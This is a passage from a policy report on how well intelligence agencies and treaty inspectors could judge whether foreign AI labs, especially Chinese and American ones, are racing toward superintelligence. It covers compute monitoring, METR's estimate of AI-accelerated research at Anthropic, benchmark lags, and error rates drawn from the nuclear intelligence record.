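Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people can do the research that advances leading AI models, a small enough group for intelligence agencies to follow. If many well-known researchers left their companies for a government site, rivals would have good reason to ask why. But headcount will become a less useful sign as AI systems take over more of the research, because a lab could then greatly increase its research effort without hiring anybody.

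The IAEA routinely searches scientific journals for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and governments could monitor AI research in the same way. A lack of publications is harder to interpret, because a company may stop publishing to protect trade secrets, to hide a government project, or both. Even open publication may not reassure a suspicious rival, just as Germany's did not reassure General Groves.

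The most direct evidence comes from a lab's released models, which outsiders can test. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently driven by models trained to reason step by step. But testing is becoming less informative. A METR update describes abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

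A test can also show a sudden improvement without showing its cause. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines one such jump by Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers rather than AI assistance. It had interviewed the people involved, but admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public. A rival that wanted to know whether AI had begun to improve itself would have had to rely on Anthropic's account.

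Released models also show only the minimum a lab can do. The lab may have a better model that it is still testing, considers too dangerous to release, or keeps for its own researchers. The last case matters most under MAIM, because a lab could carry out a recursion entirely with models that no outsider had used.

### Ideas that need few chips

Many of the ideas that improve AI leave almost no physical trace. A study that Scher cites found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing than eight H100-equivalents could provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

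But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers who want to build a leading model still have to test them on many more chips. Outsiders are therefore more likely to see a lab testing its ideas at scale than inventing them. They will still struggle to tell how good the ideas are. If a lab's algorithm makes each chip three times as effective, analysts who count only chips will underestimate the lab by a factor of three. They could also overestimate a lab that uses its chips badly.

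### What METR found inside Anthropic

A recent investigation suggests that even privileged access to an AI lab can leave much uncertain. From August to October 2026, METR, an independent group that tests AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Still, few foreign governments could expect as much cooperation.

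METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate depended on how METR measured improvement.

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
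| The same scores under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably contributed more in late 2025.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, so the public could not check it. A spy who stole that evidence could still misread it. METR wrote that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

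METR also judged that Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 had understated the acceleration. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

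The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either figure, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a threshold if AI plausibly caused it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A foreign government that relied on the company's public statements would have been told in August that the threshold had not yet been met and in November that it had, although METR's estimate was close to the one in the private August report.

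A doubled pace also implies a much larger change in researchers' work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.) Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If growth in compute provided a third to a half of earlier progress and did not speed up, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speedup.

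Researchers also need computing for their experiments. If labor and experiments contribute equally, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labor and computing. With the same computing, tripling the speed would take nine times the labor, so Cotra's range becomes 4 to 9 times the labor. She raises her estimate to about 10, because the easiest improvements run out sooner. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. These numbers are very uncertain, but even the lowest would make a count of Anthropic's researchers a poor guide to how much research it is doing.

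MAIM's red line, fully autonomous AI research, is even harder to observe. Anthropic has moved toward that line with no obvious moment when a rival could say the company had crossed it.

### Could perplexity serve as a yardstick?

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They would raise the limits over time as labs proved their safeguards, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The measure they suggested is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct next word a 10 percent chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it a 20 percent chance has a perplexity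 of 5.

Perplexity appeals to people who monitor AI because it falls both when a lab improves its algorithms and when it adds chips. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict the company's own code. A week later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from these data that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. Nobody has established how much a given drop in perplexity improves a model's research, so OpenAI's models were not necessarily becoming useful seven times as fast.

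Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push labs toward reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. A lab could then keep making its models more capable while staying within the limit.

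Even a better measure would require the lab's cooperation. Outsiders cannot calculate a model's perplexity without running it, or repeat OpenAI's test without the company's private code. Inspectors would also need to know that a lab had given them its best model rather than an older one. Scher and Thiergart suggest secure features on the chips could help confirm which model was being tested, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand tampering by a well-resourced government.

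## How well have outsiders judged China's AI progress and aims?

When American officials worry about a foreign lab racing to superintelligence, they usually mean a Chinese one. They have to judge how advanced Chinese labs are and whether China is trying to win such a race. They can check the first judgment against later models, but the second is much harder to check.

### The surprise over DeepSeek

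On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason step by step. It was open-weight, meaning anyone could download the trained model. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, who later co-proposed MAIM, put the United States two to three years ahead of China. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that DeepSeek's R1 matched a score that a proprietary model had first reached only 130 days earlier. By that measure, the American lead was about a sixth to an eighth of Schmidt's estimate.

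People who followed DeepSeek's published work had less reason to be surprised. DeepSeek had previewed a reasoning model in November 2024 and released another strong model, V3, in December. V3 scored 94.1 on a composite of four benchmarks in SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. By December, Schmidt himself was saying that China had caught up. After R1's release, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the industry trend. But he wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, so he had a reason to play down a success that seemed to show the controls had failed.

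Many people heard that R1 had cost less than $6 million. The figure came from DeepSeek's paper on V3, which reported 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek said this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. In September 2025 it reported that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000.

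Outsiders could check whether DeepSeek's figure for the training run was plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters to process each token (a word or part of one), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or roughly 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 operations in total. Spread over 2.788 million chip-hours, that is about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, which is realistic for an H800. DeepSeek's claim about the run therefore held up, but the popular claim that a small company had caught up with OpenAI for $6 million in all did not.

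The claims about DeepSeek's chips are still unsettled. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. Alexandr Wang, another of MAIM's proposers, said DeepSeek had about 50,000 of the more powerful H100s and could not admit it because of the export controls. Industry analysts also estimated about 50,000 chips, but in a mix that included weaker models designed for the Chinese market. Nobody has published proof of Wang's version. DeepSeek could also have owned many more chips than it used for one training run, so the figures of 2,048 and 50,000 could both be correct.

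### How far behind are Chinese models now?

The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and testers can run them without the developer's permission. Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The model had not changed, but this method adds a day to the lag every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

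The lag also depends on which release date is used. Willison (2026) recorded in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that customers could use the model over the internet from 23 October. Counting from that day, the lag at release falls to 52 days.

Other researchers find larger gaps. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, roughly the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind.

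Two groups have measured hacking ability separately. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lag frontier models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Barry tested a newer model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai.

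| Source | Chinese models tested | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 (2 at release) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models of 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Estimates differ partly because they test different models at different times, and partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on leaked questions, so the private figure is probably the better guide to the gap on unfamiliar work.

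General ability also doesn't predict hacking ability well. In July 2026, analysts thought Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Three days later, the British and American governments published a test of its hacking ability, in which it scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

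In August, Zhipu announced that GLM-5.3 had beaten two leading American models at finding known security flaws, though it trailed both at exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Officials would have worried too little about China if they had looked only at Kimi in July, and too much if they had looked only at Zhipu's better result in August. A low score can also reflect a developer's choice. Moonshot deliberately limited the ability of its next model, K3.1, to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

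The most alarming recent official assessment is a November 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It rejected the assumption that Chinese models remain "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Its main evidence was that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That evidence suggests a lag of about five months, close to the six months the report disputed. The report's stronger point was that such a lag gives only brief protection, because anyone can download the Chinese model and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

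Forecasters have also made the opposite error. Jamie Dborin of the software company Doubleword, who measured the lag in much the same way as Raschka, predicted in *Prediction* that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, by Raschka's count, the best open model was three months behind.

These lags all compare public models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and American labs have held back strong models such as Mythos Preview. The gap between the best Chinese and American models, released or not, could therefore be larger than the table shows, or smaller if Chinese labs are holding back more.

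America's AI lead over China looks larger in computing power than in model performance. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. An analyst who counted only chips would have expected Chinese labs to be much further behind than they are.

One explanation for China's apparent progress is distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a better one. The House committee attributes much of the progress to copying American models this way. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats distillation as only a partial explanation, because Chinese labs have also published real innovations that leading American researchers recognize. The simplest explanation that Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers for Zhipu's results is that the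 company is very good at its work. The explanation matters for judging a race because a lab that depends on copying can stay a few months behind indefinitely but will struggle to take the lead.

### Is China racing to AGI?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, called for a program like the Manhattan Project to win the lead in AGI, as The Decoder reported. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told reporters that China was racing toward AGI. The commission published little evidence that Beijing had such a program. The original Manhattan Project also began with a belief that a rival was racing toward the same goal, and that belief turned out to be wrong.

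Some evidence supports the claim. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's goal. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate aim. A 2017 state plan aimed to make China the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030. In March 2025 the US intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030.

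But a country can become the most influential AI power by getting everyone to use its products. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". Brookings' article treats Liang and Wu as exceptions among Chinese developers, who mostly compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. The government's "AI Plus" initiative promotes AI in manufacturing, health care and education. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the supposed race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative".

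Beijing's handling of chip imports is better evidence of its aims than Chinese labs' efficiency or the promotion of AI in factories. The labs have to be efficient because they have few chips, whatever they would do with more, and a government could promote AI in factories while funding a race elsewhere. After the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, China limited imports of the chip to protect its own chipmakers, according to Brookings. A government trying to reach superintelligence within a few years would probably have bought every H200 it could get. One preparing for a longer contest might well have limited imports too, so the limits are stronger evidence against a short-term push for superintelligence than against a long-term one.

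China's open releases also suggest that it is not racing to build superintelligence, since a state that wanted sole control of the technology would have little reason to let its best labs give their models away. The House committee, which is critical of Beijing, sees the releases as a plan to win markets and make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. In the same report, the committee's chairman and his colleague describe *America* as "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'". They add that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such a restriction would make this evidence against a race much weaker, although a company that only wanted to charge for its work would also welcome it.

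The commission's emphasis has shifted. USCC's *Two Loops*, a research paper published in March 2026, warns that China could gain an advantage, even without the best chips, by using open models throughout its factories and collecting the data they produce. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November, has chapters on how China uses data and on its bid to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. Neither requires a race to AGI. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticizes American strategists for fixating on the sources of their own lead and overlooking how China will play to different strengths. General Groves made a similar mistake about Soviet science.

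Part of the disagreement is about whether "China" means its companies or its government. Wu's statements suggest that at least one Chinese company wants to race, but the evidence that the government has organized or joined such an effort is much weaker. Judging by the public record, the government is probably not racing. It could decide to start, but building the chip plants it would need to race well would take far longer than making that decision.

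### Can anyone refute a hidden lead?

In May 2025 Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Commission and now its vice chair, said of China's AI developers, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain." He added, "We should assume that at all times" (The Washington Times, 2025). He had cited DeepSeek's sudden gains as a lesson. But DeepSeek had published its earlier models and papers, so its R1 model was a better argument for reading Chinese research than for assuming that China hides it.

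The assumption that China has better models than it has shown is almost certainly true in its mildest form, since every lab has an unreleased model. The strongest form, that China secretly leads, is one that no evidence could count against. People who believe it could take weak public models as a sign that China was hiding its best work well, and strong ones as a sign that it had something even better, which is how American analysts reasoned about Iraq.

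The assumption can be tested if someone states how large the hidden lead is and how long China can hide it. Suppose Kuiken had claimed that in May 2025 China had a model better than any American one, and that Chinese labs release or use their best work within a year. By mid-2026 a Chinese model should then have been far ahead of everything the Americans had released a year earlier, and probably ahead of their current models too. Instead, the best Chinese model was still months behind in December 2026. That would refute this version of the claim, but not one in which China never releases the model.

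A permanently hidden model would leave other traces. China would have to set aside a good part of its limited computing capacity for it, and its best researchers would stop contributing to public models. If American agencies repeatedly looked for these traces and found none, they should become less suspicious. Photographs eventually ended the belief in a missile gap, but an agency that assumes a hidden lead "at all times" would not change its mind even with evidence that good.

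### How American labs look from Beijing

A Chinese analyst who applied the same tests to the United States would find much stronger evidence of a race, because American executives have publicly stated their aims.

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | OpenAI knew how to build AGI and was turning toward superintelligence |
| January 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Chip controls could leave only the United States and its allies with the most powerful AI, perhaps giving them a lasting lead |
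| July 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Superintelligence was in sight, and AI systems had begun to improve themselves |
| October 2025 | Altman | OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |

American spending is consistent with these statements. By Brookings' figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. In November Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Amodei's statement would probably worry Beijing most, because it links technical success to lasting power over China. Patell and Guest think a rival would need three beliefs to justify an attack. Amodei's statement would give Beijing reason to hold the first two, but not the third, that the Americans would use their advantage to destroy the rival's independence.

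Beijing may also know things that American labs have not announced. Gladstone AI, an American company, interviewed lab staff, intelligence officers and others, and concluded in April 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American labs, according to The Washington Times. If so, Chinese officials can compare the executives' public promises with what is happening inside the labs. American officials can test open Chinese models but may know less about what Chinese labs are planning.

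Chinese leaders have publicly objected to the United States trying to keep AI to itself. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organization to govern it. The authorities restrict what Chinese analysts can publish, so officials debating within the government may be more alarmed, or more dismissive, than the writing available to outsiders suggests.

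Chinese commentators are also suspicious of the Americans who study them. When Kuiken led a commission delegation to China in July 2026, he complained that many of the meetings it had requested did not take place. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), called the commission hawkish and accused it of hyping China's advantages in data. It quoted Denis Simon, who has long studied Chinese technology, as saying that Beijing regards the commission as a policy actor rather than a neutral fact-finder. Simon said that letting technology executives speak frankly to the commission would bring Beijing risks and little strategic benefit. Beijing thus had reason to refuse the meetings even if it had nothing to hide, though Kuiken could take the refusals as another sign that China was hiding its best work.

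Chinese officials could also be too quick to see a race. American executives have to raise enormous sums, and promising superintelligence helps them do it. OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which does not fit a plan to win by any means, though a suspicious official might dismiss the proposal as public relations. Americans who quote Alibaba's Eddie Wu on superintelligence should likewise consider that his company sells the computing power such a project would need.

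## What error rates should be expected when judging a foreign AI lab?

Nobody has published a score of how well governments judge foreign AI labs. The best substitute is the record of American judgments about which countries wanted nuclear weapons. Warnings in that record had a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in the late 1950s, 9.6 in the 1960s and 3.7 overall. But to decide whether a foreign lab is racing, a government has to make four judgments, some much harder than others: whether the lab has a very large cluster of chips, whether it has trained a frontier model (one about as capable as any in the world), whether AI is automating its research, and whether it aims to reach superintelligence first.

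The table gives this report's own estimates for an agency with good satellites and some human sources. False alarms are a percentage of the labs for which the true answer is no, and misses are a percentage of those for which it is yes. The lower likelihood ratio in each row is calculated from the highest error rates in that row, and the higher ratio from the lowest.

| Judgment | Closest historical comparison | False alarms | Misses | Likelihood ratio |
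|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents or more at one site | Soviet missiles, once satellites could photograph them | 2–10% | 5–20% | 8 to 48 |
| Frontier model, not yet released | Soviet and Chinese bombs before their first tests | 10–20% | 20–40% | 3 to 8 |
| AI is automating the lab's research | Soviet biological weapons program | 20–40% | 30–50% | 1.3 to 3.5 |
| Aim of being first to superintelligence | US judgments of who wanted the bomb | 20–70% | 20–30% | 1 to 4 |

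These are informed guesses, and another analyst could reasonably double or halve most of them. The order of the rows is more reliable than the numbers.

### Clusters and models

Errors about a very large cluster should be rarer than errors about nuclear intentions, because a site that draws 100 megawatts is hard to hide from satellites. The main way to escape notice would be distributed training, which splits the cluster into many small "islands" of chips. Each island holds a full copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others only occasionally.

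*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examined whether electricity records could reveal such islands in the United States. An island of 16 H100 chips, including cooling, draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as some twenty American homes. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing power at roughly 4,000 sites, each drawing an estimated 20 to 40 kilowatts. The power company compared readings from its supply lines with those from customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

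The number of false alarms is much less certain. Parshall looked for ordinary buildings whose electricity use is almost as steady as an island's. In a sample of 796 large buildings with real meter readings, six met that description. If the same share held for all 943,000 American commercial buildings that use as much power as an island, about 7,000 would be false alarms. A model of the national building stock gives only about 14. A foreign government would also struggle to get another country's meter readings, so the method suits treaty inspectors better than spies.

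Analysts who find every building can still be badly wrong about how many chips a country has. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also finds that estimates of the total vary widely, and recommends that the US government monitor cloud companies more closely.

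Once a lab releases a model, outsiders can test it, so the second row covers only unreleased models. Those leave no evidence comparable to the radioactive debris from a nuclear test. If Bollfrass's findings in Good Authority carry over to AI, China's unreleased models would be especially hard to judge, because Chinese AI is large, complicated and dependent on imports. American and British intelligence were watching A.Q. Khan when he began importing equipment for Pakistan's nuclear program, and they still underestimated the program's progress. The second row has more misses than false alarms because underestimates were the more common error in Bollfrass's data.

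Officials would also want to know, to within months, when a rival will catch up. Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* suggests they should not expect much precision. Judgments that specified a time frame shorter than the usual ten years were about 34 percentage points less likely to be correct, after controlling for differences between countries and periods.

### Research and aims

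Judging whether AI is automating a lab's research should be harder than judging a nuclear program, because almost everything that matters happens in software and in the researchers' daily routine. Outsiders would probably need an insider to tell them, as with the Soviet biological program.

A lab's own employees may not know how much AI is helping with its research either. METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its model. METR considered the answers weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and question framing, and partly because its own earlier research had found that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. If employees cannot reliably tell their own company how much AI is helping,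 a spy who recruits one should not expect a much better answer. Much of the other evidence came from internal tests and monitoring that the company had not published, according to METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*.

Public tests can give conflicting results. IFP, an American think tank, noted in August 2026 that Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models improving on a steeper trend, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent speedup across the field. A government that relied only on the independent tests would probably have missed the acceleration that METR later found at Anthropic.

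Judging whether a lab aims to be first is the task most like the judgments in the nuclear record, so the false-alarm range in the last row runs from about the overall nuclear rate to about the late-1950s rate. The range goes no lower because no agency has yet had the chance to learn from its mistakes about AI labs, as the CIA did from the mistakes in its nuclear estimates.

An agency must also decide whose aim it is judging. Experts surveyed for *USG Role in Advanced AI Development* estimated a 34 percent chance that the US government would lead the project that builds the first of a class of very advanced systems. That total includes 14 percent for a government-led consortium of laboratories, 9 percent for a single contractor and smaller chances for three other arrangements. If the government did lead, the experts thought there was a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence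 agency would control the system. Together these figures imply about a 16 percent chance of a government-led project under military or intelligence control, the outcome that would probably alarm Beijing most.

A government that wants to attack a lab only if it is racing and close to success must get all four judgments right. Suppose it is 95 percent sure of the cluster, 80 percent sure of the model, 60 percent sure that AI is automating the research, and 48 percent sure of the aim, with each figure assuming the earlier judgments are correct. The chance of getting all four right is 22 percent. Perfect satellite pictures of the cluster would raise it only to 23 percent, while certainty about the aim would raise it to 46 percent.

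### What would an alarm mean?

The next table applies the three historical ratios to a lab that an agency already considers 5, 20 or 40 percent likely to be racing. The "no alarm" rows use the same nuclear records. For example, in the 1960s the agencies predicted restraint in 23 percent of the cases where a country sought the bomb and 92 percent of the cases where it did not, so a prediction of restraint cut the odds that a country was seeking the bomb to about a quarter of their previous level.

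| Chance beforehand | Agency's finding | Ratio of 1.1 | Ratio of 3.7 | Ratio of 9.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Alarm | 5% | 16% | 34% |
| 5% | No alarm | 4% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 20% | Alarm | 22% | 48% | 71% |
| 20% | No alarm | 17% | 7% | 6% |
| 40% | Alarm | 42% | 71% | 86% |
| 40% | No alarm | 35% | 16% | 14% |

If racing is rare, most alarms will be false even when the agency performs as well as it did in the 1960s. If the chance of racing is 5 percent before the alarm, about two alarms in three would be wrong. But that starting figure is a guess. Two officials who both give the agency's alarms a likelihood ratio of 3.7 could hear the same alarm and put the chance of racing at 16 percent or 71 percent, depending on what they believed beforehand. Better collection on this one lab might not settle that disagreement.

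Whether an alarm justifies a strike depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 60 percent, three of the nine alarms in the table would each justify one. A leader who feared losing everything might have a threshold of 2 percent and would strike after all nine alarms and after seven of the nine findings of no alarm, so the intelligence would hardly affect the decision.

The "no alarm" rows are easy to neglect, as an essay about a huge military complex near Beijing illustrates. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site. The essay then adds that a covert program would of course try to hide such evidence. That is true, but as with Iraq's weapons, a careful search that finds nothing should still reduce suspicion. Suppose an analyst starts at 20 percent, and a search would find signs of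 computing at 80 percent of real sites and wrongly find them at 5 percent of ordinary ones. Finding nothing should lower the estimate to 5 percent. (The essay was based on what its author called a preliminary, non-specialist review, which should lower it by less.)

### How do false alarms add up?

A government would assess foreign labs repeatedly. If it reviewed five labs every three months, it would make 20 assessments in a year. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm among 20 harmless assessments is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. A 5 percent rate is lower than any in the nuclear record. At the 1960s rate of 8 percent, the chance would be 81 percent, and at the overall rate of 21 percent, it would be 99 percent.

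Analysts' errors are correlated because they reuse sources and assumptions. If the 20 assessments drew on only five separate bodies of evidence, each used four times, the chance of at least one false alarm would fall to 23 percent. If they all depended on one source, it would be 5 percent. The average number of false alarms would still be one, however many sources the assessments shared. A government would therefore face false alarms less often, but each time many analysts would agree and the alarm would look well supported. This happened with Curveball. It could happen with AI too, since many public estimates of hidden computing capacity start from the same Epoch AI data.

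Correlation between assessments also makes it more likely that all of them miss a real program. If an agency misses 23 percent of real programs, three independent assessments would all miss the same program only about 1 percent of the time. If all three had the same blind spot, they would all miss it 23 percent of the time, and repeating the assessment would not lower that rate.

A government could reduce its risk of acting on a false alarm by waiting for a second alarm. With a likelihood ratio of 9.6, one alarm would raise a 5 percent suspicion to 34 percent, and a second, independent alarm would raise it to 83 percent. If the second analyst had relied on the first one's source, the figure would stay at 34 percent, so officials should find out where a second alarm came from before counting it. Waiting would also mean acting on fewer real programs, since two independent assessments would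 both detect only about 59 percent of them.

### How do published estimates compare?

The published figures mostly concern hidden hardware. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a contest between technology for hiding nuclear programs and technology for finding them. Its detection rate comes from IAEA standards, which aim for about a 90 percent chance of catching a significant diversion of nuclear material. That implies a miss rate of about 10 percent, in the middle of the range given above for large clusters. But the 90 percent figure is a target, not a measured result, and it concerns material taken from stocks that inspectors already know about. The model applies it to secret enrichment, which inspectors in Iraq failed to find for years.

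MIRI, a research institute that has drafted a treaty to restrict AI development, is also fairly optimistic. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods makes it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret. If that means what US agencies mean by "very unlikely", the chance of keeping one secret is 5 to 20 percent. This again matches the range for clusters, but the estimate assumes a treaty that gives investigators far more access than a rival's spies would have.

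The AI Futures Project, a research group, gives a less reassuring estimate in its work on "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. The group estimated that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could gather 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects. Of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten used as the world total, that share would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips, and the upper end would be enough for a very large cluster.

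*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on track to, at around 20 percent. This figure depends on whether anyone tries and how far they get, as well as on detection, so it is not a miss rate. But if the chance of a serious attempt were only 50 percent, an attempt would have to get that far 40 percent of the time. That is much more pessimistic than the first row of the four-part estimate, partly because the chips could be spread over many sites.

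### Does the nuclear record carry over to AI?

Nuclear analysts knew to look for enough fissile material to make a bomb, even if they disagreed about how many kilograms that took. There is no agreed amount of automation at which an AI lab becomes dangerous. IFP cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that put full automation of AI research at 2028, and a simple METR model in which AI does over 99 percent of the tasks by 2032. If these forecasts are even roughly right, every leading lab will soon be automating its research, so evidence of automation will not show which lab is dangerous. Predictions about superintelligence also seem to shift almost monthly, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. An agency could therefore never be sure it had been wrong, which would make it hard to learn from errors.

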